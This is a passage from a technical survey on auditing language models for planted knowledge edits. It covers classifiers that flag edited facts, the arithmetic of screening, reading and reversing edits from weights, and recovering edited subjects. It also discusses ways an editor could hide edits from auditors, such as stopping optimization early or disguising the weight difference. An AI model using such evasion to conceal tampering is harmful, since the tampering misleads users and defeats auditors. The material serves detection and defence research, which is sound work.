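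Their interpretation depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate units. Rotating the axes of the tiny network's hidden state makes the misleading direction look like the one that carries the input. They also can't rule out that the layer 8 MLP contains two real signals that cancel each other out, though they consider this unlikely.

A ROME edit is meant to change the model, so using an inactive pathway isn't a flaw in the edit, but it can mislead an interpretability tool. If a ROME edit at layer 5 makes GPT-J answer "Paris", a tool that searches for influential directions could find them in many of the unedited MLPs in later layers. Researchers could count how many of these directions lose their influence after removing the part of each that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

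### From injected weights to learned facts

A method that does well on INJ has found weights that a model learned to use for a particular text, and the right answer is known without relying on another localization method. A good score is therefore better evidence for the method than a successful edit at the location it picked. A poor score would also be informative, because INJ is probably an easy test. It makes a small set of neurons store a whole sentence and trains them on nothing else.

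LACUNA, the testbed that Boglioni and colleagues built, is closer to ordinary training. They continued pretraining language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mix of general text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. The general text could update every weight, but the personal details could update only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a different 5% for each of six groups of people. To check whether this restriction left a statistical mark on the chosen weights, they trained a classifier to recognize them. It scored 0.485, barely above the 0.438 expected from guessing, so the weights should be difficult to find from their statistical properties alone.

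Boglioni and colleagues used these models to test unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular information. The methods usually suppressed the personal details in the model's outputs but were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers restricted a simple unlearning method to the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted these attacks. So changing the correct weights can matter for lasting removal, even when outputs look fine without it. This may not extend to ordinary models, where no one has confined the information to a small set of weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) dispute the general assumption that confining changes to particular parameters indicates effective removal.

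Ordinary training can store a fact in any of a model's weights, including attention, and can reuse the same weights for many facts. The single-layer deletions and the confusion between related passages in DEL both suggest that memorized text is spread across many weights and possibly shares them with other text. For some facts, there may be no small set of weights that stores them. A method would still return its fixed percentage of neurons, and its INJ score would not show the problem.

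INJ and DEL also test memory for exact wording, which Chang and colleagues distinguish from knowledge of a fact. A model that knows where the Space Needle is should give the answer however someone phrases the question, and the neurons that reproduce one sentence about it may not matter for other sentences. A high INJ score is a good reason to try a method on such a fact, but the neurons the method chooses would still need a separate check, such as switching them off and asking about the Space Needle in several different ways.

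## Detecting edited facts from a model's activations and outputs

Localization methods look for the weights responsible for a fact, whether or not anyone planted it. An auditor may instead want to know whether a model that places the Space Needle in Paris learned this in pretraining or was edited to say it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a classification task. A classifier receives information about how the model responds to one prompt, without access to the original weights, and labels the answer as edited or unedited.

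### The classifier and its test

Youssef and colleagues gave the classifier two kinds of information. One is the model's hidden state, its internal vector at the prompt's last token after the last layer. The other is the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The classifier is AdaBoost, which combines many decision trees and trains each new tree mainly on the examples that earlier trees got wrong.

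Youssef and colleagues tested the classifier on edits by ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. The last two are meta-learning methods, which train a separate network to compute the weight changes. Using each method with two models (GPT-J and GPT-2 XL) and two datasets (zsRE and CounterFact) gave 16 combinations, each with 1,000 edits. ROME and MEND made one edit at a time to the original model, while MEMIT and MALMEN made all 1,000 at once. An auditor wouldn't know the wording used for an edit, so the classifier received only the model's response to a paraphrase. The researchers kept only the edits that made the new object the most probable answer to that paraphrase, which left 127 to 878 per combination.

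For each combination, they trained the classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts and tested it on other facts, half of them edited. The table shows its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged). Guessing at random would score 50%, and flagging every fact would score 66.7%.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
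|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

ROME's edits were the easiest to detect in every setting tested. As a check, Youssef and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same facts in unedited models, where it scored between 46.2% and 49.8%. The classifier therefore couldn't distinguish the facts they chose to edit from the other facts before the edits.

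F1 can hide a large number of false alarms. When half of the test facts are edited, the share of unedited facts that the classifier wrongly flags is

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE, the classifier detected edited facts with 98.6% precision and 97.4% recall, so it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. On CounterFact, this false-alarm rate was 8.7%. For MEND edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, using only the output probabilities raised F1 from 59.4% to 76.5%, but the classifier then flagged about 55% of unedited facts.

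The classifier's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of unedited facts. Youssef and colleagues describe a filter for successful edits but none for whether the model knew the unedited facts. Some of the classifier's success may therefore come from distinguishing confident answers from guesses. A harder test paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same object, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT on GPT-J with zsRE, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. The classifier still caught 91% of the edits, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to about 64%.

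The classifier needs little training data. With output probabilities alone, ten examples gave an F1 of 94.5% for ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, and 300 examples raised this only to 96.2%. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, F1 rose from 61.5% with ten examples to 68.7% with 50, and barely improved after that. For ROME, the ten highest probabilities worked nearly as well as the top 1,000, so this version of the classifier could be used on a model whose weights are private.

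### Why edited facts stand out

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit optimize the new value using a loss whose main term is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the planted answer. This term falls from 0.69 at $P = 0.5$ to 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so raising $P$ still lowers this term long after the planted answer has become the model's top prediction.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to edited facts and to facts learned in pretraining. Facts learned in pretraining received an average probability of 0.39 in GPT-2 XL and 0.49 in Llama-3-8B. Edited facts usually received much higher probabilities. The table below includes EMMET, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once.

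| Method | GPT-2 XL, standard | GPT-2 XL, stopped early | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| MEMIT | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

In the "stopped early" columns, Gupta and colleagues ended the gradient descent as soon as the planted answer was the most probable one for every prompt used in the optimization. This brought most of the probabilities close to or below the normal level. It also made each edit 39–76% faster and improved edit success after 10,000 edits, so someone trying to hide an edit would have little reason not to stop early. Gupta and colleagues didn't test detection, but early stopping should make a classifier based on output probabilities much less reliable. It may also weaken the hidden-state signal, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to the model's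 high confidence.

The meta-learning methods weaken the signal in other ways. MEND made the model more confident about unedited facts as well as edited ones, and MALMEN raised the probabilities of edited facts only slightly. Youssef and colleagues suggest this happens because these methods mostly change the last few layers.

*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) found that models edited with ROME were usually underconfident on paraphrased prompts. This finding and the higher probabilities of edited facts can both be true, because the paper compared confidence with accuracy, counting the planted answer as correct. For example, a model that gives the planted answer to 95% of paraphrases, with an average probability of 0.80, is underconfident by 0.15, even though 0.80 is far above the typical probability of a pretrained fact.

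High confidence isn't specific to weight edits. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a classifier that detects false facts inserted through the prompt, without any change to the weights. Using only the ten highest output probabilities, it achieved F1 scores above 80% on three models. It was trained on prompt edits, so this doesn't prove that a classifier trained on ROME edits would also flag prompt edits. But it suggests that the output probabilities mainly show that something has pushed the model strongly toward one answer.

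The hidden states contain more information about where the edit is. When Youssef and colleagues trained classifiers on one layer at a time, ROME and MEMIT edits became detectable at the edited layers or shortly after them. An auditor could use this to estimate how early in the model an edit begins, but would need known edits to train on.

### Other models, datasets and editing methods

An auditor usually has no list of known edits in the suspect model. If the model is a finetuned version of a public one, the auditor can edit the public version and train the classifier on that. Youssef and colleagues tested this on instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and concluded that the classifier did about as well as before. For ROME, F1 was between 91.1% and 95.0%. For ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, F1 fell only from 98.0% to 91.1%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1.4% to about 14%.

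When the test dataset also differed from the training dataset, classifiers scored 82.7–90.8% for ROME and 70.4–76.8% for MEMIT. For MALMEN, classifiers trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact scored only 25.9% on GPT-J and 6.8% on GPT-2 XL.

In all of these experiments, the classifier was trained and tested on edits made by the same method. Youssef and colleagues left detecting edits by unknown methods to future work. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) later trained a similar classifier on GPT-2 XL in *EditRisk-Bench*. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy but generalized poorly to editing methods it hadn't seen. We would expect this if each method leaves its own pattern of confidence.

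### Identifying the type of edit

An auditor who knows that a fact was edited may still need to find out whether the edit is a harmless update or an attack. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 1,432 prompts for this in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*. They edited new answers to 1,157 of the prompts into each model and left the other 275 unedited. A classifier had to choose among six labels: factual update, misinformation, offensiveness, harmful advice, bias or no edit.

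The study used four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, and three editing methods that don't need a named subject. FT-M finetunes one MLP layer, GRACE adds a lookup table between layers, and UnKE changes a layer to store free-form text. Five of the eight classifiers used the model's last hidden state. The other three ran the question and answer through BERT, a small language model, and two of these also received token probabilities. The average F1 was 0.745, and the best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time.

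Much of this score may come from the topic of the question rather than from the edit. The BERT classifier given only the text averaged about 0.78, and the better of the two classifiers that were also given probabilities averaged about 0.80. A question about whether a religious group is trustworthy suggests the label "bias" whether or not the model has been edited.

UnKE edits almost never worked on GPT-2 XL, which gave the new answer 1.4% of the time both before and after editing. A logistic regression on the hidden states still reached an F1 of 0.809. Li and colleagues take such results to mean that even failed edits leave traces, but a classifier could do equally well by recognizing the topic of the question.

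Li and colleagues' tests on unedited models support the second explanation. The correct label for every prompt in these tests is "no edit". Their reported averages over the labels imply that the classifiers labeled more than half of the prompts as edited in 21 of 24 tests. The same problem makes their transfer results hard to interpret. A BERT classifier trained on GRACE edits scored 0.754 on UnKE edits to GPT-2 XL, although nearly all of those edits had failed. Logistic regression, which doesn't receive the text directly, transferred less reliably. It scored between 0.165 and 0.419 when trained on FT-M edits and tested on GRACE edits.

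### Searching for an edit that nobody suspects

Every classifier so far is applied to an answer that someone has already chosen to examine. Detecting whether a model has been edited at all is a separate problem, which Youssef and colleagues left to future work. One could run the classifier on a long list of facts, but edited facts would be far rarer there than in the balanced tests.

Let $\pi$ be the share of facts on the list that are edited, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged fact is really edited is

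$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose an auditor screens the 244,173 facts in zsRE's training set, exactly one of which has been edited. At the rates in the best result above, ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, the classifier has a 97.4% chance of flagging the edited fact. It also flags 1.4% of the unedited facts, or about 3,400, so each flag has roughly a 1 in 3,500 chance of being right. CounterFact has only 21,919 facts, but its false-alarm rate is 8.7%, so the auditor would get about 1,900 false alarms, and each flag would have about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being right.

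Counting the flags doesn't help either, because one edit adds at most one flag to thousands, much less than the normal variation between models. At the 14% false-alarm rate from the finetuned GPT-J, the zsRE screen would produce about 34,500 false alarms.

The auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0004% to expect no more than one false alarm on the zsRE list. The existing tests are too small to measure a rate that low. The ROME test on GPT-J had 813 unedited facts, so even a classifier that made no mistakes on them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.37% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the zsRE list would produce about 900 false alarms.

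Asking about each fact in several ways would reduce the number of false alarms. If errors on different paraphrases were independent, requiring two flags would leave about 47 false alarms on the zsRE list, and requiring three would leave fewer than one. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that names the capital of France with very high confidence will probably do so however someone phrases the question, and the classifier may flag that fact every time.

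Screening works better when an attacker has planted many facts. If 1,000 of CounterFact's facts were MEMIT edits in GPT-J, the classifier would catch about 770 of them and raise about 4,300 false alarms, so about 15% of its flags would be right. An auditor could also compare the total number of flags with the number in a similar unedited model.

All of this assumes that the planted fact is on the list, though side effects of the edit loosen that requirement a little. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reports that after ROME edits to GPT-J, the planted answer had an average probability of 41% on multi-step questions for which it was usually not even a possible answer. An auditor might therefore notice something odd by asking about the right subject, without guessing which fact had changed. That still requires a list of subjects, unlike tracing the edit from the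 weights, which *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) includes among the countermeasures to malicious editing.

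## Reading an edit from the weights

An auditor who examines the weights doesn't need a list of suspected facts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of malicious editing, called for methods that determine from the weights whether someone has edited a model and what the edit changed. The auditor can learn more with a copy of the model from before the edit, because they can subtract one matrix from the other and study the update matrix $\Delta W$ on its own. Otherwise, they have to find a small change inside a matrix full of what the model learned in pretraining.

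*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) studies the harder case, in which the original weights are missing. Most of its experiments used ROME to plant single CounterFact facts, each in a fresh copy of the model.

### Columns that point the same way

ROME adds a multiple of one vector, the residual $v^* - Wk$, to every column of the output matrix. The multipliers are the entries of the row vector $k^TC^{-1}$, up to a common scale. If most of them have the same sign, the edit pushes most columns the same way and makes them more alike. Youssef and colleagues therefore measured the average cosine similarity over all pairs of columns. (They write the matrix the other way round, so they call this row similarity.)

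For multipliers $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the edit changes the similarity of columns $i$ and $j$ roughly in proportion to $c_ic_j$. The average of this product over all pairs is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2 - \sum_i c_i^2}{n^2 - n}$$

If 80% of the multipliers are 1 and 20% are −1, the average for a large matrix is about 0.36. If the signs are evenly split, it is about zero.

The two GPT models resemble the 80% case. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity was 0.00009 before editing and between 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, it rose by a factor of 8 to 27. The values after editing were tiny but far above those of the unedited matrices in any layer, so an auditor could find the edited layer by comparing the layers of one model. In Llama-3-8B, the signs were about evenly split and the similarity stayed near zero. This may be due to the activation function. Neuron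 activations in the GPT models can't fall far below zero, whereas Llama 3 multiplies two signals, and the product can easily be negative.

The failure on Llama 3 comes from positive and negative products canceling in the average, so it doesn't show that the edit left no trace.

### Guessing the relation and naming the object

Youssef and colleagues next tried to recover the content of an edit. To predict the edited fact's relation, such as "mother tongue" or "headquarters", they compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a logistic regression classifier on 50 edits per relation. The classifier was right 92–99% of the time when choosing between two relations. Its accuracy with 30 relations was 65% on GPT-2 XL, 57% on GPT-J and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

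The classifier may be recognizing the type of answer more than the relation. The subject's key hardly depends on the relation, but a "mother tongue" edit always inserts the name of a language. If so, the several CounterFact relations whose answers are languages should be hard to tell apart. Consistent with this, accuracy with 15 relations was 44–76% on CounterFact and 74–92% on a second dataset with more varied relations, which the researchers built from the Yago knowledge base.

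Their method for naming the planted object is EditScope. It treats the edited matrix as the input and trains other weights in the model to read it:

1. Add five new tokens to the vocabulary, with random embeddings. These tokens are the prompt in every case and say nothing about any fact.
2. Insert one of 600 edited matrices into the model and run it on the five tokens.
3. Adjust the other weights of one layer so that the model outputs the object planted in that matrix. Leave the edited matrix alone.
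4. Repeat with the other matrices, then test on edits that were not in the training set.

For ROME, training worked well at the edited layer or any earlier layer, and got steadily worse at later layers. The table shows how often EditScope named the right object. The researchers trained the edited layer for ROME and, for the other methods, which change several layers, the layer just before those.

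| Editing method | Model | Relations seen in training | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

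The results on unseen relations matter most, because they show that EditScope didn't just learn which answers go with which relation.

The method failed almost completely on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit avoiding overfitting, which leaves the planted object less prominent in the model. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Gupta and colleagues, in which AlphaEdit left GPT-2 XL far more confident in planted answers than MEMIT did. Spreading the edit over several matrices can't be the whole reason either, since MEMIT does that too. The five tokens may instead fail to trigger the edit. AlphaEdit confines its updates to input directions along which ordinary keys have almost no component, so a single fixed prompt may not trigger hundreds of edits about different subjects.

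EditScope also needs more than the edited model. Its 600 training matrices were made by editing the original matrix, and anyone who has that matrix could subtract it from the suspect one. An auditor without it could plant the training edits in the suspect copy, but every training matrix would then also contain the unknown edit. The relation classifier has the same limitation. Both tools are also designed for edited matrices. EditScope's training data included no unedited matrix, so it would presumably output an object even for one of those.

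### Removing the largest components

Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing edits needs no training and no original weights. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

The $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. Each component is a separate mapping from input to output, as *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) explains. The component multiplies the input's coordinate along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. By convention, the largest singular value comes first.

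A ROME update is a single column times a single row. If it is much larger than the components of the original matrix, it should appear almost unchanged as the top component of the edited matrix. This happened in GPT-2 XL, where the direction the update writes along had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the top component's direction. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the top component and 0.45 for the next. In Llama 3, it was between 0.20 and 0.37 for each of the top four, so the edit was mixed with several components of the original matrix.

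To reverse an edit, the auditor does the following:

1. Decompose the edited matrix into its components.
2. Delete the $k$ components with the largest singular values.
3. Put the remaining sum back into the model in place of the edited matrix.

Deleting a component is a form of direction ablation. Since $u_1^TW' = \sigma_1v_1^T$ for the edited matrix $W'$,

$$W' - \sigma_1u_1v_1^T = W' - u_1u_1^TW'$$

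which is the ablation formula with $r = u_1$, applied to a single matrix. This shows why the old answer can come back. If $u_1$ points exactly along the residual, deleting the component removes the whole edit. For the edited key $k$, the matrix then returns $Wk - u_1u_1^TWk$, the old value without its part along $u_1$. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, that is usually a small loss.

Deleting the top singular component loses a lot in two dimensions. The edited matrix from the earlier two-by-two example has singular values of about 2.27 and 0.62, and its top component writes along $(0.93, 0.36)$, close to the residual's direction, $(1,0)$. After deletion, the key $(1,1)$ maps to about $(0.05, -0.14)$, so the deletion removes the planted value $(3,1)$ without restoring the original value $(1,1)$.

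The table gives results for 310 ROME edits per model. The first number is the share of edits for which the model again predicted the same next token as before the edit, and the second is the share for which it still gave the planted answer.

| Components deleted | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% / 100% | 0.3% / 100% | 1.0% / 100% | 0.7% / 100% |
| 1 | 87.1% / 7.4% | 32.3% / 60.7% | 5.5% / 95.5% | 31.9% / 62.9% |
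| 5 | 91.3% / 1.9% | 77.4% / 3.2% | 66.8% / 20.3% | 56.8% / 34.2% |
| 15 | 93.9% / 1.0% | 78.7% / 2.3% | 80.0% / 6.5% | 62.6% / 24.5% |

The best results were 94.5% on GPT-2 XL, 80.0% on both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% on Qwen2.5. An auditor couldn't choose the best $k$ for each model, because that requires knowing the original answers, but deleting 15 components came within two points of the best result on every model.

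These scores depend on one token, so a match doesn't always mean the model has recovered a fact. Asked what Tim Tebow plays, the original Llama 3 continued with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model with "for the New York Jets". In another case, the original model gave a singer's citizenship as Canadian, and the repaired one said he was from the United States. Comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens gives a fuller picture. Their divergence from the original model's probabilities fell from 6.04 to 0.01 on GPT-2 XL, which is nearly complete recovery, and from 8.99 to 1.53 on Qwen2.5. Deleting 15 components from edited copies of Llama 3 didn't lower their scores on six standard language tests.

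### Edits that are not in the largest components

The method relies on the edit being large compared with the rest of the matrix. ROME's formula doesn't require the edit to be large, and other editing methods can produce a different pattern.

The method fails most clearly on AlphaEdit. On GPT-2 XL, its best result for a single edit was 81%, but this required deleting 475 of up to 1,600 components (about 30%) from each edited matrix. On Llama 3, its best result was 64%, after deleting 2,162 of up to 4,096 components (more than half).

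At that point it is doubtful whether the method has found the edit. Editing one fact with AlphaEdit adds only a rank-one update to each matrix. Yet when Youssef and colleagues planted 1,000 facts in one batch, the best results were about the same (81% and 63%) and took 550 and 1,065 deletions. If the deletions were targeting the edits, removing a thousand facts should take far more deletions than removing one. The deletions may instead be weakening these MLPs until other layers determine the answer. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen components would be a useful comparison.

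AlphaEdit edits usually leave the old answer recoverable. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) restored GPT-2 XL's original prediction for 80% of edits by adding a learned prompt prefix, without changing the weights. Training the prefix required the original model.

MEMIT falls between ROME and AlphaEdit. For single edits, the best restoration rate was 75% on Mistral-7B, with more than 50 components deleted, and 55% on Qwen2.5. For batches of 1,000 edits, the rates fell to 67% and 47%. With MEND, by contrast, deleting one component restored 74% of GPT-2 XL's original answers and deleting three restored only 20%, so an auditor who deleted 15 as a precaution would restore fewer answers than one who deleted only one.

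The method also can't reverse some edits in a model while keeping others. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, planted 100 facts in one copy of GPT-2 XL with ROME and tried to reverse 50 of them. Deleting the top components restored 95% of the original predictions for those 50. For the other 50, the resulting model's predictions matched the edited model's only 21% of the time. The original and edited models agreed about that often, so the deletion had effectively removed all the edits.

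Jiang and colleagues' alternative shrinks individual entries of the top $u_i$ and $v_i$, using multipliers learned from the facts to be reversed. This restored 96% of the targeted predictions and preserved 74% of the others. A simpler approach, using AlphaEdit to edit the targeted facts back, restored 85% and preserved 85%. On zsRE, however, the learned multipliers preserved more of the other predictions than re-editing did, 77% compared with 47%. Both approaches require knowing which facts were edited. They also use the model with its top components deleted as a guide to the original answers, so they do poorly where deletion does. For AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, deletion and these two approaches each restored only about half of the original predictions.

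*One Mask to Rule Them All* describes another way to reverse edits, which switches off a learned set of individual weights.

### Has anyone edited this matrix?

Deleting components can also help an auditor decide whether a matrix contains an edit. If a planted fact dominates the top components, deleting them should change the model's behavior more than deleting the top components of an unedited matrix would, even on unrelated text.

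Youssef and colleagues tested this with 100 Wikipedia passages. They deleted the matrix's top components, from 0 to 15 of them, had the model continue each passage by five tokens at each of the 16 settings, and counted the different continuations. A matrix whose top components hardly matter would give the same continuation all 16 times. GPT-J averaged 1.37 different continuations per passage with its original matrix and 2.46 with a ROME-edited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 with the original matrix and 1.84 with the edited one.

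This is close to what an auditor needs, since it requires no suspected facts, no training and no original weights. But a difference between averages doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The comparison also used edited and unedited versions of the same matrix. An auditor has only one version and would have to compare it with other layers, where the normal count could differ. A count based on the top 15 components should miss most AlphaEdit edits, given how many deletions it takes to remove them.

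These tools find edits by features that the editing method creates, such as columns that point the same way or one oversized component. There is no reason to expect either feature in a fact learned in ordinary training, so success here is little evidence of whether a tool could find such a fact.

### Subtracting the original weights

The problem changes when the auditor also has the original model. This could happen when someone edits a public model, or when a developer releases a model both before and after an edit. Sun and colleagues studied this situation as a privacy risk. For example, if a developer edits a model to remove someone's phone number, the difference between the two versions could reveal whose number it was.

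Besides showing which matrices changed, $\Delta W$ reveals how many facts the editor planted and which subjects they concern. For MEMIT, this follows from the rewritten form of the update given earlier, which rests on an identity that multiplying out both sides confirms (with $C$ for the earlier $C_0$):

$$\left(I + K_1^TC^{-1}K_1\right)K_1^T = K_1^TC^{-1}\left(C + K_1K_1^T\right)$$

Moving each bracket to the opposite side as an inverse turns the original update into the rewritten one. Multiplying that by $C$ gives

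$$\Delta W\,C = A\,K_1^T, \qquad A = R\left(I + K_1^TC^{-1}K_1\right)^{-1}$$

so every row of $\Delta W\,C$ is a weighted sum of the $N$ edited keys.

The converse also holds if no key or residual in the batch is a linear combination of the others. $A$ then has $N$ independent columns, so some matrix $L$ satisfies $LA = I$, and $L\,\Delta W\,C = K_1^T$. Each edited key is thus a linear combination of the rows of $\Delta W\,C$, so the rows span the same space as the keys, and $\Delta W$ has rank $N$, the number of edits.

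For ROME, there is only one key, and every row of $\Delta W\,C$ is a multiple of it. The earlier two-by-two example confirms this:

$$\Delta W\,C = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6 & 1.6\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 1, and the nonzero row is 1.6 times the edited key, $(1,1)$. The corresponding row of $\Delta W$, $(0.4, 1.6)$, points in a different direction, so the auditor has to multiply by $C$.

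In practice, the count of edits will be less exact. Rounding the stored weights adds small errors in every direction, so the auditor would have to count only the singular values of $\Delta W$ that are clearly larger than the rest. Two edits about the same subject could also look like one.

AlphaEdit reveals slightly less about the keys. In the first round of editing, the rows of its $\Delta W$ are combinations of the projected keys $PK_1$, so the auditor does not need to multiply by $C$. The part of a key that $P$ removes has no effect on the update, so it cannot be recovered from $\Delta W$ alone, but the auditor can still compare the part that remains.

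### From a key to a name

A key is a list of thousands of numbers, and the algebra doesn't turn it into a name. Sun and colleagues do this by comparison with a list of candidate subjects:

1. Take $\Delta W$ from the lowest edited layer. No edit has changed the layers below it, so the original model still computes the same keys there.
2. Compute $\Delta W\,C$ and find $N$ perpendicular unit vectors that span its rows. Call the matrix with these vectors as columns $V_N$.
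3. Put each candidate name into a generic sentence, such as one about the person's mother tongue, and run the original model to get a key $k_c$.
4. Score the candidate by the share of its key's length that lies within the space of edited keys, and return the $N$ candidates with the highest scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_N^Tk_c\|}{\|k_c\|}$$

In the two-by-two example, a candidate with the key $(1,1)$ scores 1, one with $(2,0)$ scores 0.71, and one with $(1,-1)$ scores 0. A generic sentence is enough to compute a candidate's key because a subject's key barely changes with the relation.

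Sun and colleagues compared this with a method that uses only the models' outputs and picks the subjects whose predictions changed most. The table shows the share of edited subjects that each method found among 2,000 candidates after a batch of 100 CounterFact edits. Random guessing would find 5%.

| Model | MEMIT, weights | MEMIT, outputs | AlphaEdit, weights | AlphaEdit, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
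| GPT-J | 95% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 68% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 59% | 95% | 51% |

The AlphaEdit results are the most informative, because EditScope could hardly read AlphaEdit edits. Once the original weights are removed from the matrix, AlphaEdit's subjects are as easy to identify as MEMIT's. So the earlier experiments were difficult because the edit had to be separated from the rest of the matrix, not because information about the edit was missing.

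For ROME, the method found the subject every time, but this result covers only five edits for each combination of model and dataset.

The auditor doesn't need the editor's exact $C$. For MEMIT, an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000, even when the samples came from a different collection of text. After ten successive rounds of 100 edits, the method still found at least 95% of the subjects.

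A more serious assumption is that the candidate list includes the edited subject, as it always did in these experiments. When Sun and colleagues expanded the list to 10 million names, recall fell by no more than three percentage points. But if the edited subject isn't on the list, the method will return the wrong names that match best. A low score might warn the auditor, at least for a single edit. Including the subject among millions of candidates is a much weaker requirement than guessing the edited fact, though the list could still miss an obscure or invented subject.

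### Recovering the question and the old answer

Knowing that an edit concerns the Space Needle doesn't tell the auditor whether it changed the location, the height or the architect. For this, Sun and colleagues turn from the weights to the outputs. They combine each recovered subject with 1,000 candidate sentence templates and measure the entropy $H$ of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more tokens. Each template's score is

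$$\frac{H_{before} - H_{after}}{H_{after} + 10^{-9}}$$

A fall in entropy from 3 to 1 scores 2, while a fall from 3 to 0.01 scores 299. The score is therefore much higher for templates on which the edited model has become almost certain.

After 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right template ranked first for 47–51% of subjects and was in the top 20 for 94–99%. On zsRE, whose prompts are questions, it ranked first for 8–33% and was in the top 20 for 55–83%. Expanding the list to 10,000 templates lowered the top-20 rates by one or two points on CounterFact and by up to 11 points on zsRE.

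This step depends heavily on the edited model's overconfidence. Ranking templates by lowest entropy after the edit, without using the original model, put the right one in the top 20 almost as often on CounterFact (92–99%), though it ranked first less often. Stopping the editor's optimization early, as Gupta and colleagues did, should therefore make the template harder to recover. The auditor should still be able to find the subject, because the rows of $\Delta W\,C$ contain the key regardless of the model's confidence in the new answer.

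Some of the failures are side effects of the edit. For Anaal Nathrakh, a band whose place of origin the edit changed, the right template ranked only 17th. Templates about where something has its headquarters or was developed scored higher, so the edit had made the model more certain about other location questions too. In other cases, the edit raised the entropy on its own prompt, and the right template ranked between 700th and last.

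With a subject and a template, the auditor can prompt the edited model for the planted answer and the original model for the original answer. Given only the two models and the candidate lists, Sun and colleagues recovered the original answer within 20 guesses for 74–81% of the CounterFact edits and 42–65% of the zsRE edits. Their first guess was correct for 32–35% of the CounterFact edits and 7–28% of the zsRE edits.

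All of this assumes that the edit is the only difference between the two models. If someone has also finetuned the edited copy, $\Delta W$ contains both changes, and the auditor again faces some of the problem of finding an edit among other learned weights. Sun and colleagues also showed that an editor who expects this analysis can disguise the trace, though a strong disguise harms the model somewhat.

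## What undoing an edit shows about how it works

Deleting the largest components of a ROME-edited matrix often brings back the model's old answer without restoring the original weights, so that answer must come from something the edit left in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. On this account, the edited layer writes an oversized signal into the residual stream, attention in later layers copies that signal to the end of the prompt, and the old fact no longer reaches the output.

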